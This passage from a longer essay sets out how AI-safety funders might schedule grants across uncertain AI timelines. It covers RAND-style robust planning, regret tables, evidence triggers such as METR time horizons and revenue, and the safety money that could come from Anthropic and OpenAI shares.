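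The donor should also ask how other funders will respond. If a large foundation was about to fill the gap but moves its money to fast work because the donor has filled it, the donor has in effect paid for fast work. If ten donors with $20 million each fill the same gap without consulting each other, slow work will receive $320 million of a $680 million total, or 47% instead of 40%.

Ord could therefore be right that the field neglects slow work even if the reply to him is right that most of its people should prepare for short timelines. To settle this, someone would have to add up the field's spending by how soon each grant is meant to produce results. Ord asks funders, career advisers and movement builders to consider the whole portfolio, and grantmakers could make that much easier by publishing an expected lead time with every grant.

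## Testing a plan against many futures

The leverage calculation requires a probability for each timeline, and a board may never agree on them. Toby Ord's 80% interval implies about a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives within three years. In November, Lifland and colleagues thought full white-collar automation before 2028 was about as likely as not. A board with one member holding each view can still work out how each plan would turn out if either member were right, and look for a plan that both can accept.

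### Robust decision making

Planners at RAND began to work this way in the early 1990s. Lempert and Popper recall that they were separately studying problems such as climate change and eastern Europe's move from communism to market economies, while their colleague Steve Bankes was asking how planners could use computer models they knew were imperfect. The three set out their method, robust decision making, in RAND's *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003).

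Testing a plan against many futures was designed for deep uncertainty, in which people don't know, or can't agree on, how the main forces in a problem interact, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. AI safety has all three difficulties. Experts disagree about how much AI will speed up its own development and when transformative AI will arrive, and funders disagree about whether survival matters more than the quality of the future.

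An analysis starts with four lists, which RAND labels with letters.

| List | What it contains | Examples for a safety funder |
|---|---|---|
| X | Uncertainties outside the planner's control | Arrival date, other donors' giving |
| L | Levers, the actions available now | Size and date of tranches, reserve, triggers |
| R | Relationships between actions and results | How fast grants produce work, how much that work lowers risk |
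| M | Measures for ranking the results | Chance of avoiding AI takeover, value of the future |

A computer combines the uncertainties and relationships into hundreds or even millions of possible futures and tests a proposed plan in each. The planners find the conditions in which the plan does badly, revise it to handle them, and test it again. They want a plan that, by the standards of everyone involved, does reasonably well compared with the alternatives in most futures, even if it isn't the best plan in any of them.

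The RAND team tried this on economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. It first tested fixed policies, such as Stay the Course, Slight Speed-Up and Crash Effort, and found that none was robust. It then tried policies that set an environmental target ten years ahead and adjusted every year to reach it. One of these, No Increase, still did badly in some futures. The robust version, Safety Valve, also limited the cost of meeting the target. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) describes such a valve as a way to ensure that emissions fall without costing too much.

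The team then asked RAND experts, standing in for the opposing sides of the debate, to invent surprises that broke with current trends, and tested the policies against those too. Safety Valve still failed in a few futures. The team said that decision-makers who adopted the policy without further protection would be betting that those futures would not occur.

This was a demonstration on a simple model, and RAND says it lacked the detail to guide real policy. But its result matches what happened to Washington's gas utilities, whose fixed hedging schedules worked badly once the market changed.

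### One schedule under test

A safety funder can run a small version of this test on a spreadsheet. For example, the foundation with $100 million pays out $10 million at the start of each year from 2027 to 2036. Its grants take two years to have an effect, its money earns no return, and transformative AI may arrive in the middle of any year from 2027 to 2050. The board requires that at least half the money has taken effect by the time transformative AI arrives, and that at least $10 million is still unspent in the final year for unforeseen needs.

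The schedule meets both requirements only if AI arrives in 2033, 2034 or 2035, because too little of the money has taken effect before then and none is left afterwards.

The board now changes the plan to pay $20 million in each of 2027 and 2028, $10 million in 2029 and $5 million in each of the next six years, with $20 million kept in reserve. This version meets both requirements for any arrival from 2031 onwards, as long as the board has not spent the reserve on a false alarm. The board also adds a trigger. If strong evidence of early arrival appears during 2027, the board raises the 2028 payment to $30 million and cuts later ones, and the plan then also works for an arrival in 2030.

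To cover 2029, the board would have to pay out $50 million at the start of 2027, before any such evidence could appear. No schedule covers 2027 or 2028, because work that takes two years would not be ready. Only faster work, such as monitors for current models, could help in those years. The board has to decide whether protection for 2029 is worth the loss of flexibility, and what else to fund in case AI arrives sooner.

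Without a trigger, the revised plan works in 20 of the 24 possible years, compared with three for the original. This is not a success rate, because the years are not equally likely. On the November forecasts, the four years in which the revised plan fails could contain more than half of the total probability.

### Planned switches

The trigger in that schedule is a simple example of a planned switch. In a 2013 paper, the Dutch water researcher Marjolijn Haasnoot and her colleagues built a planning method around such switches and called it dynamic adaptive policy pathways. They start from the idea that every action has a tipping point, a condition beyond which it no longer meets its objective. A dike might be high enough until 2100 if the sea rises slowly, but only until 2050 if it rises fast.

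The planners draw the possible actions as lines on a chart like a metro map, with interchanges where they can switch from one action to another before the first stops working. They choose a first action that leaves good options for later, and decide which signs of an approaching tipping point to watch for.

London's flood defences are a well-known example. Engineers designed the Thames Barrier to protect the city until about 2030. In its Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the government approved in 2012, the Environment Agency concluded that the barrier could last until about 2070 with maintenance and improvements. The agency planned for the sea to rise by about 90 centimetres by 2100, but kept options open for a rise of up to 2.7 metres. It can wait until about 2040 to choose what comes after the present barrier, which leaves thirty years to build it. In the meantime, the agency tracks ten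 indicators and can move its deadlines. In 2023 it brought forward the date for raising the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050.

The Thames planners can work with a thirty-year lead time because the sea rises slowly and gauges measure it continuously. Safety funders will get less notice and a less reliable signal, so they need alternatives they can switch to faster. They can still identify tipping points. For example, student outreach that takes seven years to produce a researcher reaches its tipping point when the board comes to expect advanced AI to arrive within seven years. The board could then stop recruiting undergraduates and pay for experienced engineers to retrain, but it would have to prepare for that change beforehand.

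Preparing for every turn of events soon becomes impractical. Shavazipour and Stewart (2023) formulate a plan under deep uncertainty mathematically, without using scenario probabilities, as one first decision shared by all scenarios and a prepared response to each way events could unfold. With three possible developments before each of three reviews, a board would face 27 sequences of events and have to prepare 39 responses (3 + 9 + 27).

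Shavazipour and Stewart also offer a simpler approach, in which the planner looks only one review ahead and plans again after it. The board would prepare three responses at a time, which is realistic for a foundation. But it may choose something that does well at the first review and rules out better choices at the second, so it should at least check whether its first grants would be hard to reverse.

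### Three plans and their regrets

Comparing three plans shows the benefits and drawbacks of a robust choice. The front-loaded plan spends most of the budget by the end of 2029, the back-loaded plan saves most of it for the 2030s and later, and the layered plan commits it in tranches. The scores are invented and represent the total good each plan does, so they already include leverage.

| Plan | Short timelines | Medium | Long | Largest regret |
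|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front-loaded | 10 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Back-loaded | 1 | 8 | 12 | 9 |
| Layered | 7 | 8 | 9 | 3 |

The best scores in the three scenarios are 10, 8 and 12, and a plan's regret in each scenario is how far it falls short of the best score. The front-loaded plan has regrets of 0, 1 and 7, the back-loaded plan 9, 0 and 0, and the layered plan 3, 0 and 3. The layered plan ties for best on medium timelines and comes second on the other two, but its largest regret is 3, compared with 7 for the front-loaded plan and 9 for the back-loaded plan. A board that wants to keep its largest possible regret small should therefore choose the layered plan.

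A board that can agree on probabilities should compare expected values instead. Let p be the chance of short timelines, with the rest split evenly between medium and long. The expected values are then:

- front-loaded: 6 + 4p
- back-loaded: 10 − 9p
- layered: 8.5 − 1.5p

The back-loaded plan is best when p is below 20%, the layered plan between 20% and about 45%, and the front-loaded plan above that. These boundaries assume that the remaining probability is split evenly between medium and long timelines. If it all goes to long timelines, the layered plan is best between 33% and 57%. If it all goes to medium timelines, the layered plan is best up to 25% and the front-loaded plan above that.

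Layering alone does not guarantee scores this good. A funder who put half the budget into each of the other two plans would score 5.5, 7.5 and 8.5 if returns never diminished, which is worse than the layered plan on every timeline. The layered plan can do better because a smaller early budget can go to only the best early projects, and because triggers can move money when evidence appears.

Without either advantage, the half-and-half plan's largest regret, 4.5, would still be the smallest of the three plans. But its expected value would always be the average of the other two plans' expected values, so it could never beat the better one. A funder who cares only about expected value therefore has reason to layer only if returns diminish or useful evidence will arrive in time. The evidence for diminishing returns is fairly good, since grantmakers have often run short of strong projects. It is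 less certain that useful evidence will arrive early enough.

### Investments that suit every timeline

In RAND's 2026 report on AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues advise planners to treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, much as military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan even if they think it unlikely. The report then separates investments that are worthwhile on any timeline from those that make sense only on some.

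| | Worthwhile on any timeline | Dependent on the timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, tracking of capabilities, forums for international coordination | Strict safety requirements soon (assumes short timelines); waiting to see how jobs change (assumes longer ones) |
| AI companies | Safety research and evaluation capacity | No example given |
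| Research funders | Better forecasting methods and measurement of capabilities | No example given |

The first group is mainly skills and institutions. Sarma and colleagues expect these to last because they do not depend on one kind of AI system. For the second group, Sarma and colleagues want decision-makers to state the timeline they assume and to review the decision as evidence comes in.

They also set out the argument for leaning towards short timelines. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards while governments improvise rules. If it arrives in 2050, the only apparent downside of preparing in the 2020s is that evaluators, monitoring systems and trained staff were in place early, and these would have been useful anyway.

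The opposing argument is that the downsides of preparation are easy to underestimate. Money spent on a speculative danger cannot go to present problems. Hasty regulation can favour large companies over start-ups, obstruct open-source developers and prevent people from using current AI for defence. Nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted, so these losses attract less attention than a disaster would. The argument for caution also sets no clear limit on spending, since a possible catastrophe can justify almost any extra amount.

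Much of this second argument is about regulation, which matters less to a foundation that pays for research, but the point about present uses of money applies fully. In the table, the front-loaded plan still does some good on long timelines, but it scores 7 points lower than the back-loaded plan. The argument for leaning towards short timelines depends on this loss being small, which is plausible if the money funds an evaluation team that keeps working, but not if it funds tools that fit only the models of 2027.

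Sarma and colleagues prefer investments that are useful in every scenario, but they classify investments by reasoning about them, whereas the 2003 team ran plans through a model. Their first group is also less robust than its name suggests because, as they concede, many of these preparations may not mature in time on the shortest credible timelines. They advise starting immediately with whatever can be done quickly. On short timelines, a new evaluation institute could be ready too late, while an extra grant to an experienced team might help within months. A board therefore needs to know an investment's lead time before calling it robust.

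### Ord's objection to minimising regret

Toby Ord thinks people choose badly when they pick the plan that minimises regret over the one that maximises impact. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80,000 Hours, 2026) lists this among fourteen common mistakes. In the interview, *Where AGI timelines go wrong* (80,000 Hours, recorded July 2026), he imagines finishing a book manuscript just as transformative AI arrives. He would feel terrible, but that would not show that he had been wrong to start. A project that would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternative is still the better choice if the risk of early arrival cuts its expected value by 20% or even 50%.

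The regret Ord describes is a one-sided feeling, because an author notices three wasted years more readily than what an unwritten book would have achieved. The regret in the table counts both losses, and it supports him in his own example. Suppose a quick project is worth 1 on any timeline, and the book is worth 10 if there is time and nothing if there isn't. The largest possible regret is 1 for writing the book and 9 for choosing the quick project, so a planner who minimises the largest regret writes the book.

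The two approaches disagree when the slow project's advantage is smaller. If the book is worth 1.5, writing it still risks a regret of 1, but the quick project now risks only 0.5, so a planner minimising regret drops the book. At Ord's odds of one in five for early arrival, the book has an expected value of 1.2 and is the better choice. Minimising regret requires the slow project to be at least twice as valuable whatever the forecast, but that threshold is right only at even odds. Ord's objection is correct here, because a planner who ignores a trustworthy forecast will turn down good projects.

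The best reply is that a board's members may not agree on one forecast. In the three-plan example, one member gives short timelines a 10% chance and another gives them 60%, which puts them about as far apart as Ord and the most alarmed forecasters.

| Chance of short timelines | Front-loaded | Back-loaded | Layered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.4 | 9.1 | 8.35 |
| 60% | 8.4 | 4.6 | 7.6 |

The first member prefers the back-loaded plan, which the second thinks would lose 3.8 points compared with the best choice. The second prefers the front-loaded plan, which the first thinks would lose 2.7. Neither expects the layered plan to lose more than 0.8, so they can agree on it without first settling when AI will arrive.

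Ord could answer that the members should average their forecasts. He says in the interview that when two experts disagree, each should allow for an even chance that the other understands the matter at least as well. Their average is 35%, at which the layered plan also has the highest expected value. The two methods would have led to different plans if the average had been below 20% or above 45%. If the members sincerely accept the average, they should follow it. If they agreed to it only to end an argument, the losses that each expects are a better basis for the decision.

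Ord also wants society to prepare for more than one date. He compares AI to a volcano that some experts expect to erupt within a year and others in ten years or more. The nearby town needs an evacuation plan for the first case and should also start on earthworks to divert the lava in the second. But he wants individuals to specialise in what they are best placed to do, while the community as a whole covers every timeline. This suits small donors, but a foundation that supplies a large part of the field's money has more reason to make its own budget robust to different timelines, because few others could make up for its mistakes.

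### Who chooses the futures and the plans

A board that agrees to minimise its maximum regret can still reach almost any answer by changing which scenarios it includes. If it leaves out long timelines, the front-loaded plan has the smallest maximum regret, at 1. If it leaves out short timelines, the back-loaded plan does, at zero. A planner who favours one plan can therefore get it chosen by calling a scenario too unlikely to include.

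RAND makes this harder by using large sets of futures and by asking people with opposing views to propose surprises. A safety funder could have the long-timeline scenario written by a sceptic and the short one by someone who expects AI in 2027. It should also add futures that differ in something other than the date, such as one in which AI companies stop giving outside evaluators access to their systems.

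The result can also depend on which plans are on the list. Suppose someone proposes a fourth plan, which invests almost everything until the 2040s and scores 0, 2 and 20. Its largest regret is 10, so the board won't choose it. But it raises the best score on long timelines from 12 to 20, which raises the layered plan's largest regret from 3 to 11. The back-loaded plan's largest regret stays at 9, so the board now chooses that plan, even though neither plan's scores have changed. Expected value doesn't have this flaw, because adding a plan doesn't change the expected values of the others.

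A board can protect itself by also setting a minimum score for every scenario. With a minimum of 6, only the layered plan passes, whatever other plans are on the list. The minimum is also a judgement, since the front-loaded plan passes too at 5 and no plan passes at 8. The board should therefore agree on the scenarios, the plans and the minimum before anyone calculates a score.

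## Which evidence should release the next tranche

In the schedule tested above, the board brings $10 million forward if strong evidence of early arrival appears during 2027. "Strong evidence" is too vague to use, because after November's news one director could say that it had appeared, while another could object that the news was one report about one company.

A usable trigger has an indicator that somebody measures regularly, a threshold, a named person who decides whether the indicator has crossed it, and a response that the board has already approved. The trigger must also name the estimate it uses, because different methods can put the same indicator on either side of the threshold. METR, for example, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate ran from 1.1 to 2.9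 times depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR's main figure from test scores was 1.9. A funder whose trigger was "twice the historical rate" would have released the money on METR's conclusion but not on the 1.9.

The indicator should also be able to change the board's mind about timelines, which it can't do if it would appear on almost any of them. When METR (2025) asked experts and superforecasters what would alter their odds of a sharp acceleration, both groups said that AI beating people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, a test of research engineering, would do little to change them. Many already expected it by 2027.

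### How much warning is enough

Let A be the time between AI crossing the threshold and the arrival of transformative AI. Four delays use up some of it: measuring and publishing the result (m), approving the grant (d), hiring (h) and producing something useful (r). The grant can help only if

A > m + d + h + r

The work can do some good only in the time left over. The board can cut d to a few days by approving the grant in advance, and shorten h by choosing the grantee in advance.

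The first delay, m, is easy to overlook. An ordinary METR evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The Anthropic investigation took eleven weeks, and METR published it in November 2026, thirteen months after the faster progress began.

Nobody knows A in advance, so the board has to estimate the chance that a grant will be in time. The table assumes A is equally likely to be anything from 6 to 30 months. The delays, in months, are invented.

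| Work | Measure | Approve | Hire | Produce | Total | Chance of being in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors from an existing team | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 88% |
| The same, with a slow measurement | 13 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 20 | 42% |
| New evaluation institute | 2 | 3 | 7 | 12 | 24 | 25% |
| Doctoral training | 2 | 3 | 7 | 72 | 84 | 0% |

A slow measurement halves the value of a trigger even for fast work. No trigger of this kind can help doctoral training.

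### The length of tasks AI can finish

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that it expects an AI agent to complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR posted new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the newest models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task models can handle doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

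Longer horizons suggest that AI is getting closer to running whole research projects, which could shorten timelines by speeding up AI research. The doubling time is a better basis for a trigger than the horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. However, a systematic error in the human task times could make the horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, so a reported horizon of 40 hours could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

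In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

A board can get more warning by lowering its threshold. If the indicator doubles every T months, dividing the threshold by k means it is reached T × log₂(k) months earlier. At 3.6 months per doubling, 18 months of extra warning requires dividing by 32. To get that much warning before AI can finish month-long tasks (about 160 hours), a board would have to act when AI can finish 5-hour tasks, roughly where the best measured model stood in January 2026. A threshold that low will also be reached in many futures where progress later stalls.

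### Capability scores and revenue

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, so it can remain useful after any one of them saturates. Its rate of increase is more informative than the score. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that growth on Anthropic's own version of the index rose from about 15 to about 29 points a year around October 2025.

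A lasting increase of this kind would be good evidence for shorter timelines, but it takes time to detect. At 15 points a year the index gains about 4 points a quarter, and at 29 it gains about 7, so one release that adds 5 points fits either rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure across all companies. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

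Revenue shows what customers will pay for, which is harder to inflate than a test score. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added revenue to their forecasting methods in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* because nobody knows what time horizon would mean that AI can replace software engineers. They prefer a third measure, how much AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies.

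Revenue can mislead in both directions. A speculative boom raises it, and a price war or a shortage of chips holds it down. A company that keeps its best models for its own research might sell less as the danger grows. Revenue is therefore better used to confirm another indicator than as the sole reason to release money.

### RAND's two signs

In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues propose two signs that should make planners revise their assumptions about long timelines. One is AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. The other is AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research.

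AI has not yet met the first sign on METR's measure, which stands at about one work week. If the trend continues, the measure will reach two weeks in March 2027. OpenAI's figures also fall short. In September, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But RAND gives no success rate for the sign, so somebody could declare it met after a single impressive project.

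Whether AI has met the second sign depends on how one counts. In November, OpenAI published measurements of its own research in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. People still choose the research priorities and judge the results. On these figures, AI does less than half of OpenAI's research.

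Anthropic may be further along. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, close to the twelvefold gain that staff informally report. If AI takes over a share f of their work and the rest takes as long as before, productivity rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f). Automating half the work therefore doubles productivity, and a tenfold gain requires automating 90%. By that calculation Anthropic has passed RAND's second sign, but the calculation relies on self-reports and a rough model. METR's guess that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration doesn't settle whether Anthropic has passed it, because the guess is about AI's share of the extra speed, not its share of the work.

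### False alarms and missed alarms

Suppose there is a 20% chance that transformative AI will arrive within three years, and an indicator gives an alarm 80% of the time if it will and 20% of the time if it won't. The chance of an alarm followed by early arrival is 16% (0.2 × 0.8), and the chance of an alarm without early arrival is also 16% (0.8 × 0.2), so only half of all alarms are correct. With a second, independent indicator of the same quality, the board could release the tranche when either indicator gives an alarm or wait until both do.

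| Rule | Early arrivals it catches | False alarms when arrival is later | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Either of two | 96% | 36% | 40% |
| Both | 64% | 4% | 80% |

A board could release small grants for work that would be useful anyway when either indicator is met, and large grants only when both are. The second indicator adds much less if it tends to be wrong in the same cases as the first. METR's time horizon and the Epoch index both rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers, so it would be better to pair either one with revenue or a test of judgement than to pair them with each other.

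A test can miss an alarm because it has run out of hard questions. Cotra noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, in March 2026, that METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A trigger set at 40 hours could not have worked reliably until METR published results from longer tasks in November. A board should therefore meet whenever an indicator saturates or an evaluator loses access, just as it would if the indicator had crossed its threshold.

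Those monitoring AI models can also be late to recognise that a model has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders cannot easily check whether this has happened. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

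Better access would only partly solve the problem. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that people with different assumptions about AI research may read the same new data differently, so extreme acceleration could be hard to detect or rule out in advance. This is a good reason to fund some protection against short timelines without waiting for a trigger.

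### Automatic rules or judgement

Sarma and colleagues warn against treating indicators as tripwires that automatically trigger a response. AI passed professional examinations and saturated tests that their designers expected to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, experts disagree about what it means when AI crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. RAND would instead use the indicators to structure regular assessment.

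The history of ignored milestones is weak evidence against automatic rules. If governments had not committed to any response, their inaction shows what can happen without a rule. RAND's other objections are stronger, particularly for laws that affect a whole industry. A foundation that releases a small grant on a false alarm does much less harm than such a law would.

If funders rely only on judgement at set dates, reviews can run late or be too far apart to keep up with new evidence. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, planned to review its timelines every quarter, but other work helped delay its second-quarter update until 16 August. METR's report then prompted an extra update in November. RAND considers annual assessments too slow if transformative AI could arrive in the late 2020s. At METR's latest doubling time, the horizon grows tenfold between annual reviews and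 1.8-fold between quarterly ones.

A board can combine the two methods. When an indicator crosses its threshold, a named officer releases a small sum that the board approved in advance, and the board meets within 30 days to decide whether to release a larger one. If the board declines, it records why, much as Washington's gas utilities must explain their hedging decisions.

The people who set a threshold may be tempted to move it once AI reaches it, or to deny that AI has reached it. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. In early November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. A foundation's trustees may face a similar temptation if they are reluctant to spend the reserve.

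Some changes to a threshold are reasonable. Kokotajlo once thought that AI would need an 80% time horizon of three years to replace software engineers, but he cut that to one year after seeing what Opus 4.6 could do. A board can allow such changes only at scheduled reviews, with written reasons, and never for a tranche whose indicator has already crossed its threshold.

### What should lengthen a plan

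Some of November's evidence points to slower progress. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations in METR's new tests, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares benchmark trends with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the benchmark trend implied a horizon of 26.7 hours in September, 133 times OpenAI's own estimate of about 12 minutes. Comparing the same models reduces the ratio to 33. However, Naam had no comparable data from Anthropic, which may be the company where AI speeds up research most. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026) stresses METR's finding that no visible bottleneck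 would stop the acceleration at Anthropic from continuing.

One period without a large jump in AI capabilities is not enough reason to lengthen a funding plan. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* noted that a possible jump to an eight-hour time horizon had not happened, but fifteen months later the horizon was about a work week.

The board would have better grounds to expect longer timelines if the doubling time for AI task horizons returned to its historical rate of about seven months and stayed there for two updates, if real-work horizons stopped growing for a year, or if countries made a binding agreement to slow development. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in training compute and in the human research workforce to slow, which would matter more if AI's own contribution to research levelled off too. The board could then postpone later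 calendar tranches that pay for quick work, and put more money into student outreach and other slow projects.

A board should require more evidence to lengthen a plan than to shorten it, because shortening too late may leave it with nothing ready when transformative AI arrives, while lengthening too late means it has spent some money sooner than it should have. Repeated false alarms could still drain the reserve, so the board should also limit how much its triggers can release between full reviews, for example to a third of what remains.

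## Funds whose size depends on AI company shares

A board that lets each trigger release at most a third of the remaining reserve has to know what the reserve is worth. Many of the people now preparing to give large sums made their money from AI companies and still hold it in shares, so their budgets rise and fall with AI share prices. In theory, that could help a safety funder.

### Holding shares that rise with the danger

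The Effective Altruism Forum essay *When to diversify?* defines mission-correlated investing as holding assets that gain value in situations where money does more good. A foundation that fights climate change might buy oil shares, because oil companies tend to prosper when people burn more oil, which is also when the foundation has more damage to prevent. Roth Tran (2019) built the first model of this choice in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* and called the strategy mission hedging.

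Suppose AI is equally likely to advance fast or slowly. A foundation can keep $100 million in cash, or buy AI shares that will be worth $160 million if AI advances fast and $40 million if it advances slowly. Either way, it has $100 million on average. If each dollar does three units of good in the fast case and one in the slow case, the foundation does 200 million units of good on average with cash and 260 million with shares. If each dollar instead does one unit in the fast case and three in the slow case, the average is still 200 million with cash but falls to 140 million with shares.

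The general rule is

average good = average L × average M + Cov(L, M)

where L is the leverage of a dollar, M is the money available and the covariance is positive when the two rise together. In the first case, in millions, that is 2 × 100 + 60.

These figures assume that returns never diminish. If instead each doubling of the money adds a fixed benefit proportional to leverage, the foundation should put 83% of its fund into the shares when leverage is three times as high in the fast case. It should put in 33% when leverage is one and a half times as high, and nothing when leverage is equal.

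Roth Tran's result depends on a foundation's spending becoming more cost-effective as the problem gets worse. She told the American Economic Association (2019) that it was "a specific strategy for specific foundations" and would not suit a university, whose goals have little to do with oil.

In *A preliminary model of mission-correlated investing*, Dickens extended the standard theory of portfolio choice to work out how much a donor should hedge. He applied the model to AI in *Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission hedge AI progress*. Under most of the assumptions he tried, moving money into a hedge did less good than borrowing to enlarge a diversified portfolio.

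Concentrating a fund in AI shares exposes it to larger price swings, which reduce compound growth. An investment's typical growth rate is roughly its average yearly return minus half its variance. A broad fund with 15% volatility and 5% typical growth turns $1 into about $2.70 in twenty years. AI shares with the same average return but 30% volatility would typically grow by 1.6% a year and turn $1 into about $1.40. A donor preparing for 2045 therefore gives up much more growth by holding AI shares as a hedge than one preparing for 2029.

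### Anthropic's three channels

Most of the new donors own AI shares because they founded or joined an AI company, not because they chose the shares as a hedge. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 in November 2026. On the morning of 4 December, the price reached a record $124.17, then fell to $114.44 by 9:47, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026).

Canelakes (2026) describes three channels for Anthropic's giving in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. The table updates their values using a share price of $114.44. The employee figures start from an estimate by the news site TechCrunch.

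| Channel | Value | Earliest large sales | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $97 billion | No timetable announced | The fund already holds the shares |
| Employees' pledges | $28 billion | Spring 2027 | Employees choose the causes |
| Company match on those pledges | $64 billion | No separate date announced | Depends on employees' gifts |
| Founders' pledges | $154 billion | Partly May 2027, the rest by November 2027 | Revocable |

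The fund holds 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company, counting shares that employees and others have a right to receive. Its value changes quickly. The shares touched $73.85 in the last week of November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). The fund was worth $63 billion at that low and $105 billion at the December high.

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in the employee programme. The company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for each that newer employees pledge. Most shareholders cannot sell for up to 180 days after the November prospectus, or until mid-May 2027, though the restriction could end sooner after first-quarter results. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many employees also cannot give away most of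 their shares before then. Some will give through donor-advised funds, which let donors recommend grants later. These funds have no annual payout requirement, so the money could stay there for years.

The seven founders have pledged 80% of their own shares. Their shares are restricted for up to 365 days, with some free after about 180 days. The company's filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't settled the amounts, dates or recipients.

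Under Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may also add another 2% of the company to the fund for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. If the baseline is $83, as TechCrunch reported, the first threshold is $124.50, and the price on 4 December came within 33 cents of it. At the threshold, the fund's existing shares would be worth $105 billion and the extra 2% would add $42 billion. A 50% rise in the share price would more than double the fund, from $70 billion to $148 billion.

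The rule works like a triggered tranche whose indicator is the share price, but the board can decline to act. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company generally elects most of the board.

### OpenAI's foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that controls OpenAI by appointing its board, whereas Anthropic owns its fund. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, values the foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion, which implies that OpenAI is worth $500 billion. Investors valued the company at about $850 billion in early 2026, which would make the stake worth about $220 billion.

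In October 2025, the foundation announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to health and curing diseases and to what it calls AI resilience, meaning technical protection against the risks of AI. It didn't say how it would divide the money between the two.

### How much is meant for safety

Anthropic has not promised any part of its fund to AI safety. It keeps its safety research inside the company because that work also has commercial value. It mentions using the fund for large donations to traditional nonprofits, direct payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. It rules out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, which excludes some of the policy work that safety donors support. Separately, the company has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

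Employees can support any charity. Pollard found nonprofits hoping for money for causes from global health to animal welfare. Coefficient Giving, a large safety funder, raised its commitment to the global health grantmaker GiveWell to $1 billion in July.

If even 5% of the employees' pledges and the company's match went to safety, the field would receive $4.6 billion, enough to fund it for nine years at $500 million a year. But a funder setting its budget now cannot treat that money as promised.

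### Money that arrives at the wrong time

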